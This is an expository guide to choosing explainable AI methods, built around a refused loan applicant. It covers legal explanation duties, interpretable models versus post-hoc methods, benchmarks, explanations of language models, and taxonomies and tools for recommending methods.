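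A lender resembles the recruiter more than the hospital, so fairness would probably come third. The four kinds of explanation in the lending example mainly supply the rationale. A responsibility explanation has to give the applicant the name of a person or department to contact, and a fairness explanation requires the lender to test the whole model. The ICO says that the ranking is "not an exact science", and recommends documenting the choice and keeping the lower-ranked explanations available.

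The ICO's guidance describes good practice and has less force than the American or EU duties. The ICO wrote it before Parliament changed the rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, so a British lender should check the current version before relying on it.

### Matching the duties to the refused applicant

None of these texts prescribes an explainable AI method. The matches below are inferences from their wording.

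| Source | What the explanation must or should contain | What could meet it | What would probably fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | How the lender actually used the person's data to reach the result | Counterfactuals covering all the data used; attributions or a rule in plain words | A complex formula alone; similar cases alone |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Information that lets the deployer interpret the output | A global explanation with instructions; attributions for each case | A counterfactual for one applicant |
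| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Attributions or a rule, with an account of the staff's part | Any of the four kinds alone |
| ECOA and Regulation B | Specific and accurate principal reasons | Attributions; a rule for an automatic refusal | The closest counterfactual; similar cases |
| ICO advice, rationale type | Why the system led to the decision | Any of the four kinds, if the reader can follow it | Technical output without a translation |

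An American notice to the refused applicant could be as short as "debt ratio, length of employment, income", a list the attributions supply directly. In reply to a GDPR request, the lender could state that it used these three facts and would have approved the loan with an income of 58,000, a debt ratio of 22.5 per cent or 6.5 years of employment, with the other two unchanged.

If the lender swapped the two answers, the American notice would be based on the closest counterfactual, so it would name only income and omit the two larger reasons. The European applicant would learn from the list which data the lender used but, unless the lender added the scores, not how those data led to the refusal.

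### A framework for high-risk uses

Where the law leaves the method open, a lender still needs criteria for choosing. Krutský, Němeček and colleagues, in *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI*, published in 2025, reduce 17 properties from earlier work to six desiderata, meaning desirable qualities:

- **faithfulness:** the explanation reflects what the model does
- **robustness:** it survives small changes in the input
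- **intuitiveness:** a lay person can understand it
- **verifiability:** an expert can compare it with existing knowledge
- **actionability:** it suggests how to change the output or the model
- **scalability:** a computer can produce it in reasonable time for a large model

The framework is a flowchart with two starting points, and the user works from both. From the first, the AI Act's high-risk areas, the user sorts uses by their main effect on people. Lending, for example, decides access to a resource, so its explanations need verifiability and actionability. The second starting point is the reader's role and purpose. Every reader needs faithfulness. An applicant who wants to know how to change the decision also needs intuitiveness and actionability. A deployer checking the model against its own expertise needs robustness and verifiability, and an auditor checking compliance needs verifiability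 and scalability.

For the refused applicant, the combined list is faithfulness, verifiability, actionability and intuitiveness, which favours a counterfactual. But Article 86 requires the main elements of the decision and doesn't mention advice on changing it, so an actionable explanation could still omit something the applicant is owed. Krutský and colleagues acknowledge a dispute over whether the AI Act requires explainable AI methods at all. Their flowchart doesn't score individual methods, so the lender must judge which ones have these qualities.

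They also suggest making the list before choosing the model. Their example is a camera system that monitors students for cheating during an exam. If a neural network classifies the raw image, the school may be limited to saliency maps, which are feature attributions for parts of an image. A system that first extracts facial features and then classifies them could also support counterfactuals.

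## Check what the model allows: readable models, post-hoc methods and language models

A school that hasn't built its exam monitor yet can choose a model that supports the explanations it wants. A lender more often has a model in use already, and that model can rule out some explanation methods, however good their explanations are. Which methods remain depends on how much of the model the lender can see, what the inputs are, whether they are correlated, how long the model takes to run, and whether the lender is free to replace the model.

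### Limits the model sets

LIME, SHAP and counterfactual searches need only a model's inputs and outputs. Gradient-based methods use the model's internal calculations to measure how much the output changes when each input changes slightly. Dhar and colleagues treat the need for access to a model's internals as one of the main differences between methods. A lender that buys its scores from a credit agency can't use a gradient-based method unless the agency gives it that access.

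The kind of output also matters. Suppose the agency returns only "approve" or "refuse", without a score. If we start from the average applicant and change the features one at a time to the refused applicant's values, the lending formula still approves after any one change and refuses after any two. Whichever feature changes second is therefore held responsible for the whole refusal. Averaged over the six possible orders, each feature is responsible for exactly a third, so the lender no longer learns that income mattered less than the other two. A counterfactual search still works without the score, because it only needs to find where the decision changes.

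Some kinds of explanation make sense only for some kinds of data. "Income at most 45" is a useful condition because the applicant understands what income is. The inputs of an image model are pixels, and nobody can act on a rule about the brightness of a single pixel, so explanations for image models usually have to refer to regions or recognisable objects.

Correlated inputs are a problem for any method that mixes values from different cases. Suppose the lender's model also used age. A method that combined one customer's age of 25 with another's 22 years of employment would run the model on someone who started work at age three. The training data contains no such people, so the model's output is close to arbitrary, but it would still count towards the attribution. The lender needs a method that avoids implausible combinations, or one that treats age and employment as a single group.

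Computing time is roughly the number of model runs multiplied by the time per run. A method that needs 2,000 runs takes two seconds if each run takes a millisecond, but 100 minutes if each run takes three seconds. That is too long for the loan officer, who has three minutes per file.

A lender that can replace its model can escape most of these limits by using one that people can read.

### Rudin's case for replacing the black box

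Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, partly because an explanation simpler than the black box it describes must be wrong somewhere. An explanation can also match the black box's outputs while relying on different features.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model to imitate COMPAS. That model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so COMPAS could have produced similar scores without using race. The formula was secret, so nobody outside the company could read it to find out whether it used race.

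A complicated score also makes mistakes more likely. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, and if clerks mistype 1 per cent of them, about 73 per cent of the forms will contain at least one error. The score doesn't account for how serious the current charge is. Judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know they have to.

The proposed alternative to COMPAS is a short set of rules that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A program called CORELS found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida, where their rates of correct and false predictions were similar to those of COMPAS.

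CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimizes the share of training cases the list gets wrong plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, an extra rule is included only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard because there are so many possible lists, but CORELS can discard most of them without checking each one. It took less than a minute on the Florida data.

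A related program, RiskSLIM, produces scoring tables with whole-number points. In its table for predicting an arrest within three years of release, a 20-year-old with two prior arrests, one for breaking a local ordinance, gets 3 points, which corresponds to a risk of 88.1 per cent. A probation officer can do the sum by hand and see immediately if someone has entered the wrong age.

Rudin also rejects the idea that interpretable models must be less accurate. DARPA announced its explainable AI programme with a chart of accuracy against explainability that was not based on data and had no units on its axes. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York, Rudin found that the performance of different algorithms on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1 per cent. The team gained more by reading its models to find and correct errors in the data and false assumptions. Benchmarks that compare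 models on fixed data can't measure this benefit.

### How much accuracy an interpretable model costs

Many of the best interpretable models for tables of data are generalised additive models (GAMs), which give each feature its own curve and add up the results. The lending formula is a simple GAM in which every curve is a straight line. Another GAM could give more points for the second year of employment than for the twentieth. Some versions add a surface for certain pairs of features, which could represent the earlier 4-point penalty for combining a low income with a high debt ratio.

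*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compares models for tabular data on 51 datasets chosen from 1,053 candidates. It gives each model an Elo rating, as in chess, based on how often it beats the others. A model with a 400-point lead over another is expected to beat it on 91 per cent of datasets. *TabAbax* (November 2026), a report on a new model, includes the following results for the 38 datasets that involve classification, the type of task closest to approving or refusing a loan.

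| Model | What it is | Elo | How far the best model's error was below this one's |
|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 | Black box, trained in advance on other data | 1,929 | 4.1% |
| LightGBM, tuned | Black box that adds up many decision trees | 1,375 | 20.0% |
| Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), tuned | GAM | 1,268 | 22.7% |
| Linear model, tuned | Weighted sum | 1,027 | 33.1% |

The last column gives the relative difference defined in *TabPFN-3* (2026), averaged over datasets. If one model's error is 10 per cent and the best model's is 8 per cent, the relative difference is 20 per cent, although the error rates differ by only two cases in a hundred.

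LightGBM should beat the GAM on about 65 per cent of datasets, usually by a modest margin. LimiX-2 should beat the GAM on about 98 per cent. Rudin's claim that accuracy rarely suffers predates pretrained models like LimiX-2, and on these figures it no longer holds against the best of them. The claim also holds better for GAMs than for plain linear models, which EBM should beat four times out of five. The GAM does worse when the task is to predict a number. LightGBM should beat it 88 per cent of the time on the benchmark's 13 datasets of that type.

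Even these figures may overstate how well a readable GAM predicts. TabArena normally trains eight copies of a model on different parts of the data and combines them, so a lender that uses a single copy could get slightly worse predictions.

Averages also hide large differences between datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and missed cases. XGBoost, another black box built from trees, beat logistic regression by 0.015 on one dataset and by 0.616 on another, but on the second dataset a decision tree came within 0.042 of XGBoost. If the better of the two interpretable models is used for each dataset, the largest gap falls to 0.19. A lender that tries only one interpretable model may therefore miss another that performs much better.

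It is hard to know in advance which interpretable method to try. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared interpretable methods on 216 datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. EBM and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, were consistently strong at predicting numbers. The methods had no stable ranking for classification, and measurable traits of a dataset, such as its size and balance, didn't reliably predict which method would do best. Methods that search for especially small models took much longer to train.

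Other comparisons suggest that interpretable models are only modestly less accurate. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) reviews 143 papers covering 430 datasets and finds that neither type of model was consistently better, although neural networks tended to do better with more data and more features. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 drug-research tasks in which black boxes were only slightly more accurate than interpretable models.

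The models' ranking may also change when new cases differ from the old ones. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) built a GAM with pairs of features that ranked in the top third of more than 30 models on 300 datasets. They then removed whole regions from the training data of 40 datasets and tested the model on the missing regions. A lender would face a similar gap if it started lending to people on middling incomes after never having dealt with them. The GAM's performance fell less than LightGBM's. The researchers were testing their own model, on artificial gaps and only for predicting numbers, so the result gives a lender reason to run a similar test on its own data.

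A GAM can also be hard to read. A model that used every pair of 30 features would have 30 curves and 435 surfaces. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, says the surfaces learned by methods such as EBM are often so jagged that a practitioner can't check them against what experts know. Koike's alternative restricts each surface to a simple hill-like shape. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as standard GAMs and came close to the accuracy of GAMs with unrestricted pairs.

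*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) sensibly recommends starting with a simple model and measuring what each step towards complexity gains. The lender could fit a scoring table, a GAM, a GAM with a few pairwise interactions, and a black box to the same past loans, then work out how many more bad loans each would have caught than the simpler one before it. If the black box would have saved £20,000 a year, the lender can compare that with the cost of explaining it.

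### Replies to Rudin

Rudin's argument is strongest for tables with meaningful columns, which images and text don't have. Rudin accepts that neural networks are far more accurate at recognising images, and hopes to build some interpretability into them. *XNNTab* takes a similar approach to tabular data by making a neural network's internal features readable. Its network matched or beat an ordinary one on six of seven datasets and scored 0.001 lower on the other. This is encouraging, but tables with named columns are easier to start from than photographs.

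*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if nobody can interpret it. The argument is persuasive where the black box gives better results, but a benchmark score alone doesn't establish that. A model can do well on one hospital's records by relying on a quirk in them. Rudin describes an X-ray model that had learned to use the word "portable", which was printed on the images and showed what type of machine had taken them.

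In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argue for explanation methods that treat any model as a black box. Such methods let a lender change the model without redesigning the explanation, and give the applicant and the validator different explanations of the same score. They agree that an interpretable model is preferable when it is just as accurate, but consider a general restriction to such models a severe limitation.

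Some organisations can't easily replace a black-box model. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* argues that heavy investment in black boxes encourages companies to market post-hoc explanations instead of building something interpretable. Past investment may be a poor reason to keep a black box, but a lender whose software, staff training and regulatory approvals all depend on one can't switch within a month. It must still explain its decisions to applicants, so it can use a post-hoc method while it tests an interpretable replacement alongside the existing model.

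A proprietary model poses a different problem because its supplier profits from keeping it secret. COMPAS would apparently be interpretable if its owner published it. Rudin doubts that anyone could make money selling a model made of three rules, and suggests paying developers a lump sum for models that the public can then use freely. A lender can't arrange that alone, but before signing a contract it can ask for the formula, or at least for scores on altered inputs.

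Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) argue in *No silver bullet* that interpretable models need explaining too. Suppose a lender's decision tree first checks whether an applicant has been employed for more than three years. On both branches, it then checks whether the debt ratio is above 60 and, if so, refuses the loan. The path for an applicant with two years of employment and a ratio of 70 contains two conditions, but the debt ratio alone was enough for the refusal.

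Such redundancy was common in their experiments. For some datasets, on average, about 60 per cent of the conditions on a decision tree's path were unnecessary, as were about 50 per cent of the conditions a person would take from a rule list. In a published tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease, at least 10 of the 19 conditions on one path were redundant. It can be even harder to decide whether any change to the inputs would alter the output. For rule lists, this problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves it quickly for every list.

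This weakens the claim that an interpretable model is its own explanation, but it isn't an argument for black boxes. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's software removed the redundant conditions in a fraction of a second per case, and could prove that the shorter explanation was correct. That is a good reason to use an interpretable model, but it doesn't justify giving an applicant the whole tree.

### Two meanings of "explainable" in policy

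If a rule only requires an "explanation", it is unclear whether an approximation is enough. In *Explainable AI Policy*, Witzel, Gonnet and Snider (2024) want policymakers to distinguish ante hoc explainability, which comes from the model's own form, from post-hoc explainability, especially for high-risk uses. They would also assess whether people can understand an explanation, whether it is correct and whether it covers the whole process. An explanation can meet one of these criteria and fail another, as Dun & Bradstreet's statement about equal weighting did.

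The three run a company that sells its own technique for explainable models, so they would benefit from stricter rules. Their proposal also leaves out generative AI. The distinction is still useful, because an auditor who knows that a lender's reasons come from LIME can ask how often LIME disagrees with the model. If the reasons come directly from the lending formula, the auditor can check the arithmetic instead.

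Rudin goes further and considers banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. People would argue over what counts as "equally accurate" under the ban, and Rudin concedes that applying it too broadly could drive companies away. The reporting duty seems the better place to begin, because it would require little work and would expose organisations that never tried an interpretable model.

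### What happened when people could see the model

Even a perfectly faithful display of a model can mislead its users. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model was a weighted sum, like the lending formula. Some participants saw a version with two features and others a version with eight, and half of each group saw the weights while the other half saw a black box. All versions gave the same prediction for every apartment that allowed a full comparison, so only the presentation varied.

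In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then assessed twelve more. For each of the twelve, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. A fifth group worked without a model.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at guessing its predictions than any other group. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box followed theirs. Following them more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate than its users on ordinary apartments.

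The last two apartments were included to mislead people who relied on the model. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and took no account of how unusual it is to have more bathrooms than bedrooms. One apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model's price was far too high. People who could see the weights stayed closer to that price than people who couldn't. The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People with no model estimated its price best, followed by those with a black-box model and then those who saw the weights.

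A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave much the same results. Participants who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing the model's predictions and made the largest errors in their own estimates.

The researchers suspected that the numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In a third experiment, 1,000 people gave their own estimates for all twelve apartments before they saw the model. Those shown the weights then corrected its mistakes better than similar groups had previously. In the fourth, some participants saw a note that an apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

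The participants were online workers paid a small amount, not professional valuers, and none of them saw a post-hoc explanation. The experiments therefore don't show that a black box with SHAP scores would have worked better than the visible weights. They do suggest how the lender should present its formula. A loan officer could record their own assessment of the file before seeing the score, and the screen could flag unusual cases, such as a 45-year-old applicant with no recorded employment, above any list of weights.

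### Explaining a language model

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It has too many weights for anyone to read, its owner may keep them secret, and a single answer can take seconds. Suppose the lender uses one to read letters from employers and label each job "secure" or "insecure". In one letter, the employer says it has renewed the applicant's fixed-term contract twice, and the model labels the job "insecure". The four kinds of explanation also apply here, along with two new ones. The findings in the table are invented.

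| Explanation | What the lender might learn | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Token attribution | "Fixed-term" did most to make "insecure" likely | Probabilities of the answers, or the model's internals |
| Edited prompt (a counterfactual) | With "permanent" instead of "fixed-term", the answer is "secure" | Answers only |
| Extracted rule | 97 of 100 sampled letters containing "fixed-term" get "insecure" | Many answers |
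| Influential training text (example-based) | Certain training documents did most to produce this answer | The training data, and usually the internals |
| Stated reason | The model writes that the contract could end | Answers only |
| Reading of internal features | A feature linked to temporary work was active | The internals |

Token attribution works much like the attribution of a loan decision. One version removes each token in turn and measures how far the probability of "insecure" falls. It suits one-word answers best, because a 200-token reply to a 300-token letter would give the lender 60,000 scores to look at, one for each pair of tokens. Removing words can also leave sentences that no employer would write, just as changing values in a loan application can produce a 25-year-old with 22 years of employment.

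The lender can check an edited prompt, like any counterfactual, by running it. But a language model's output is usually partly random, so one changed answer proves little. If the original letter gets "insecure" in 19 of 20 runs and the edited one in 3 of 20, the lender can be fairly confident that the edit mattered. The edit should also change only one thing, because rewriting the whole letter in a warmer tone would leave the cause unclear.

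Rules work for narrow tasks with a few possible answers, but they are hard even to state when the answer is a page of advice. To find influential training text, the lender has to estimate how the model would differ if it had been trained without a given document. Searching the training data for similar letters is much easier, but similarity doesn't show that a letter influenced the model.

The model's own stated reason is the easiest explanation to get and the easiest to misread. The model generates it in the same way as any other text, with no guarantee that it describes how the model reached its answer. A sensible person would say "The contract could end" about this letter, so the model may well give that reason whatever led to the label.

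The lender can test for this by adding a line to the prompt saying that the branch manager considers the job secure. If the answer changes to "secure" and the stated reason now cites the two renewals without mentioning the manager, it has left out what changed the answer. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a reason that mentions the manager could still omit something else. Many models also write out their working before they answer. The lender can alter a step in that working and let the model continue. If the answer never changes, the model probably wasn't relying on that step.

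Researchers with access to a language model's internals can also use probing, circuit tracing and sparse autoencoders. In probing, they train a small, separate model to predict some fact, such as whether a contract is temporary, from the language model's internal numbers. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the language model may not use it. In circuit tracing, researchers look for the parts of the network that pass such information on to the answer, for example by changing the values of those parts and checking how the answer changes. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses the internal numbers as a combination of a few active features, which researchers then try to name from the texts that activate them. The names are guesses, and the autoencoder loses some information.

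Dhar and colleagues consider circuit tracing and sparse autoencoders best suited to developers, and probing to validators. They consider counterfactuals suited to validators, people who use a system's decisions and people affected by them. That seems right for the lender. A loan officer deciding whether to overrule the label needs to know that one word decided it, and the edited prompt shows this without access to the model's internals. A developer who has to stop that word from affecting the model's output may need to know where in the network the effect arises.

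### Using a language model to write the explanation

A lender can also use a language model to explain a different model. In Bello and colleagues' framework, an ordinary explanation method first analyses the prediction, experts can then refine the result, and a language model turns it into plain language for people outside the field.

For the refused applicant, the lending formula supplies the three attribution scores, and the language model only has to turn them into a paragraph. We therefore need to check that the paragraph agrees with the scores, but not how the language model works inside. The language model might rank income first, although income counted least, because income often comes first in letters about loans. It might also mention savings, which the formula never uses, or advise lowering the debt ratio to the average, which isn't enough to reverse the refusal.

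If the scores come from a post-hoc method, the letter can be wrong because the scores misdescribe the lending model or because the text misdescribes the scores. The lender should check for each error separately, keep the original numbers with the letter, and reject any draft that mentions a feature the lending model doesn't use. With only three features, a fixed template with blanks for the numbers would work just as well, with no risk of adding a fourth feature.

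## Narrow the field with taxonomies and decision trees

A lender that has written its specifications, checked its legal duties and ruled out the methods its model can't support may still have dozens left. *A Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Approach for the Selection of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) works from a list of 113. People often choose for convenience. In a survey reported in *Position* (2026), 52.9 per cent of respondents chose methods that were easy to implement or well documented, and 47.1 per cent chose popular ones. Only 29.4 per cent cited rigorous research behind the method. Taxonomies, decision trees and recommendation software make the choice more deliberate.

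### What a taxonomy sorts by

A taxonomy gives each method a set of labels. The usual ones describe:

- **stage:** whether the explanation comes from the model's own form or from a post-hoc procedure
- **scope:** whether it is local or global
- **model access:** whether the method is model-agnostic, meaning that it works with any model, or model-specific
- **output form:** numbers, rules, text or pictures
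- **data type:** tables, text, images or time series
- **function:** how the method gets its information, for example by altering inputs or by following gradients

Sorting methods this way narrows the choice but doesn't determine which one to recommend. If the lender's model were a black box, the refused applicant would need a local, post-hoc, model-agnostic method for tables. LIME, Kernel SHAP, anchors and counterfactual searches all have those labels, but only the counterfactual search is designed to find a change that would get the loan. Recommending it requires connecting a property of the method to something the reader needs, then checking that the connection holds in practice.

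Schwalbe and Finzel merged the categories of more than 50 surveys into one taxonomy and illustrated it with more than 50 methods. They argue that people need to know which properties methods can have before they can write sound requirements. That is reasonable, since a lender that has never heard of model access won't think to ask its supplier about it. But they leave particular uses out of scope, so the lender can use the taxonomy as a checklist but must decide for itself which properties matter.

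### IBM's decision tree

Arya and colleagues arranged their taxonomy as a tree of choices, to go with IBM's AI Explainability 360 software. The user works down through these nodes:

1. **Static or interactive?** A static explanation stays the same whatever the reader does. With an interactive one, the reader can ask for more detail or another kind of explanation.
2. **Data or model?** The user may want to understand the dataset or the model fitted to it.
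3. **Local or global?** The explanation can cover one output or the whole model.
4. **Direct or post-hoc?** For a global explanation, the alternative to a post-hoc method is a model that people can read. For a local one, it is a self-explaining model, which outputs a reason with each prediction.
5. **In what form?** A local post-hoc explanation can consist of samples, meaning similar cases, or of features. A global one can be a surrogate, which is a simpler model that imitates the original, or a visualisation of part of the model.

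Each path ends in the name of a method from the software, or in a question mark if the software has none.

The paper follows three people at a bank through the tree. One of them, a loan officer, wants to know whether the model was right to recommend approving a customer called Alice. The officer chooses static, model, local, post-hoc and samples, and arrives at ProtoDash, which finds past applicants similar to Alice. If the training data included earlier officers' reasons for their decisions, the officer could instead take the self-explaining branch, which leads to TED (Teaching Explanations for Decisions). TED learns to give a reason in the officers' own language along with each decision.

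Bob, whose application the bank refused, wants to know why and what he could change. He follows the same path as the officer until the last node, where he chooses features and arrives at the Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM). CEM looks for the smallest part of the input that is enough to keep the decision, and for things that must be absent to keep it. In the lending example, any two of the refused applicant's three values are enough for a refusal when the third is average. One thing that must be absent is an extra £18,000 of income, which would reverse the refusal.

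A bank executive cares less about single customers than about whether the model's reasoning is sound in general. The executive therefore chooses global, post-hoc, surrogate explanations, which leads to ProfWeight. This method uses a complex neural network to work out how much each training case should count, then retrains a simple model on the reweighted cases. Arya and colleagues also mention the option of learning a short set of if-then conditions from the original model's predictions.

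In all three stories, the user already knows what form of explanation would help. The loan officer's last choice is between samples and features, which is exactly what a lender would want advice on. The officer in the earlier specification needed feature attributions, and the tree would lead there just as readily, because the user makes that choice.

The applicant has a worse problem, because Arya and colleagues place saliency maps, LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations on the same branch (static, model, local, post-hoc, features). An applicant who reaches the end of it could receive the scores −5, −6 and −6, or be told that an income of £58,000 would have been enough. Only the second answers Bob's question about what to change. In the paper, Bob gets a suitable method because CEM was the only one of the software's original eight methods that explained single decisions by the features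 of a table. The software has since grown to 21 methods, and the tree doesn't help users choose between CEM and any other method on that branch.

### Why taxonomies disagree

*A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) examined eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 and found four approaches to building a taxonomy.

| Approach | Typical categories | Whom Speith thinks it suits | Main fault |
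|---|---|---|---|
| Functioning-based | Altering inputs; using the model's structure; combining other explanations | People developing new methods | Omits what the reader receives |
| Result-based | Feature importance; surrogate models; examples | People choosing a method for an application | Omits how the method works |
| Conceptual | Stage, scope, model access and other dimensions | People who want an overview of the field | Mostly technical, so less useful outside computer science |
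| Mixed | Simplification; feature relevance; visual; local | Newcomers | Shows overlapping categories as if they were separate |

The result-based approach is closest to the lender's problem, and the four kinds of explanation for the refused loan come from a taxonomy of this type. Speith recommends this approach for choosing a method because people making that choice usually have a good idea of what their users need, but a lender without a specification doesn't have one.

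The faults of the mixed approach are easiest to see with LIME. It fits a simple model, scores features, can display its results as a picture and explains one output at a time, so it could plausibly go in all four categories. Different taxonomies list it under surrogate models, simplification or feature importance, and a newcomer might not realise that the first two mean the same thing.

Some of the disagreements go beyond names. One taxonomy treats counterfactuals as local explanations, and another treats them as examples. Two papers also contradict each other about DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, which are attribution methods for neural networks. One says that only DeepLIFT works by altering inputs, and the other says that only integrated gradients does. A lender that filtered methods by function would get a different shortlist depending on which paper it used.

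Speith proposes three remedies. The first is a combined taxonomy, which starts from the conceptual approach and adds function, result and output form as further dimensions. A method can have several labels in one dimension, so LIME can be both a surrogate model and a feature relevance method. The second is a searchable database that classifies as many methods as possible. The third is a decision tree for choosing a method, or several trees for different fields, since a method good enough for film recommendations may not be good enough where lives are at stake.

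The combined taxonomy removes many of the contradictions, but it doesn't help the applicant much. Speith puts counterfactuals under feature relevance, next to SHAP, and suggests that new subcategories could separate methods whose results mean different things. Methods that combine several techniques are also hard to place. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, gives the example of a counterfactual search guided by attribution scores, which can correctly have several labels at once. Zhong instead proposes recording each step by which a method turns evidence into an explanation. This record could help an auditor trace a claim in a refusal letter, though Zhong notes that it doesn't show that the explanation is faithful or that anyone understood it.

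### Tools that recommend a method

Jullum, Sjødin and colleagues presented *eXplego* in 2023 in direct response to Speith's call for a decision tree. This web tool recommends one of 13 methods after two to five questions, with examples to help the user answer each one. It covers only post-hoc, model-agnostic methods for tabular data. Unlike in IBM's tree, users who want to explain a specific prediction by its features must choose between the effect of *observing* the features' values and the effect of *changing* them.

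If the user chooses observing, the tool recommends Shapley values or a simpler method that considers one feature at a time. If the user chooses changing, the next question is whether the output is a category or a number. For a category, such as "refused", the tool recommends anchors for keeping the decision and counterfactuals for reversing it. For a number, it recommends LIME for features acting together, or a plot of how the prediction varies with a single feature.

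Jullum and colleagues built the tree from their own experience and a study of the best-known methods, and they report no test with users. While building it, they found that SAGE, which divides a model's overall performance among its features, had no version that accounted for dependence between features. The tree doesn't cover privacy or legal requirements, so a lender has to apply those separately.

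eXplego only covers ways to explain an existing model, so it can't lead a lender to replace a black box with a readable model. The decision tree in *Post-hoc vs ante-hoc explanations* (Retzlaff, Angerschmid and colleagues, 2024) includes that option. It helps users choose between six common approaches, some ante-hoc and some post-hoc, based on their trade-offs. The researchers built it from a literature survey and interviews with five experienced data scientists, who also helped them assess how well the six approaches work in practice. Data scientists would use such a tree, so their views are relevant, but five interviews can't show whether applicants or doctors end up with better explanations.

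Some tools recommend methods without using any information about the person who will read the explanation. *PnPXAI* (2025) detects the type of data and the model's architecture, looks both up in a table and returns the methods that work with that combination. For a ResNet-50, a common image network, that answers questions about pictures, it suggests nine methods, all of them feature attribution. This saves a developer from trying software that won't run, but it doesn't narrow the list by what the reader wants to know.

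*VirtualXAI* (2025) recommends methods that have scored well on datasets with similar features, such as the number of columns, their distributions and the subject area. Two lenders with similar data would match the same past results, even if one wanted letters for its applicants and the other a report for its auditor. The framework also uses GPT-generated personas to assess explanations, which is cheaper than recruiting people, but a lender would learn little from them about how real applicants would react.

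### Recommendations from scores and ratings

*A Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Approach* presents a tool, developed at the Technical University of Košice, that ranks methods by the user's priorities. The tool first filters the 113 methods by labels such as scope and data type. The user then supplies test results for the remaining candidates and a weight for each metric. Ten formulas rank the candidates, and each formula gives a candidate one point for every other candidate it outranks.

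One of the paper's examples uses a German credit dataset and published results for four attribution methods on 23 metrics, including people's answers to survey questions. SHAP scored 29 of a possible 30 points, LIME 20, SmoothGrad 9 and integrated gradients 2. A formula weighted the metrics, favouring those on which the methods differ widely and which overlap little with other metrics. This is convenient with 23 metrics, but it can give a large weight to a metric that isn't important to any applicant.

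The tool also checks whether the top-ranked method stays first when the weights change. It adds the same amount, between −0.4 and +0.4, to every weight and rescales them to sum to one. In the credit example, LIME came first in 81.5 per cent of these runs and SHAP in 15 per cent, so the paper concludes that LIME is the more dependable choice.

That conclusion is too strong. With 23 metrics, the average weight is about 0.04. If two metrics have weights of 0.02 and 0.08, adding 0.4 makes them 0.42 and 0.48, so the second metric goes from counting four times as much as the first to counting only slightly more. Many of the runs therefore give all the metrics nearly equal weight. They show that SHAP's lead depended on the original weights, but not which weights are right. Neither result could have led the lender to a counterfactual, because none of the four candidates was one.

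Reis, Gonçalves and colleagues (2025), in *A context-aware decision support system for selecting explainable artificial intelligence methods*, instead consulted people at Bosch's car electronics plant in Portugal, which wanted to predict changes in demand for components. They interviewed one senior employee, whose only requirement was that explanations be visual, so they prepared eight kinds of chart. Five Bosch specialists, mostly data scientists, and five academic researchers rated how much they trusted the model before and after seeing each chart, and how satisfied they were with the explanation.

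The system turns each person's ratings into numbers from 0 to 1 and combines them as follows:

**method's score = sum of [e × (w × trust + (1 − w) × satisfaction)] ÷ sum of e**

Here e is a weight for the rater's experience, and w is the importance the rater gives to trust. "Trust" is the change in trust after seeing the explanation, scaled so that no change gives 0.5. The experience weights can decide the result. In the paper's example, two junior staff with weights of 0.25 each give a method full marks, and a senior colleague with a weight of 1 gives it zero. The score is 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.33. If the junior and senior weights were swapped, it would be 2 ÷ 2.25, or about 0.89.

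None of the charts raised trust much. The Bosch group rated a "waterfall" chart highest, partly because a more experienced member liked it, but its members disagreed about it more than about most others. The researchers preferred a "decision plot". Both charts show SHAP values, as do two of the other six, so the raters were partly choosing between drawings of the same attributions. With ten raters, the differences could also be due to chance.

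This is more contact with users than most selection tools have had, and it shows that one company may need different explanations for different staff. But Reis and colleagues measured trust and satisfaction, not whether anyone predicted demand more accurately, so a chart that made people trust a poor model would have scored well.

Two proposals from August 2026 use language models to help choose a method. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices* (2026) describes a framework for very small computers, whose limited memory restricts which methods they can run. A language model suggests methods that suit the reader's goals. Ordinary software then removes those the device can't run and keeps the ones that no other candidate matches or beats on every criterion. Human experts are supposed to review the result, but the study tested only the computational steps.

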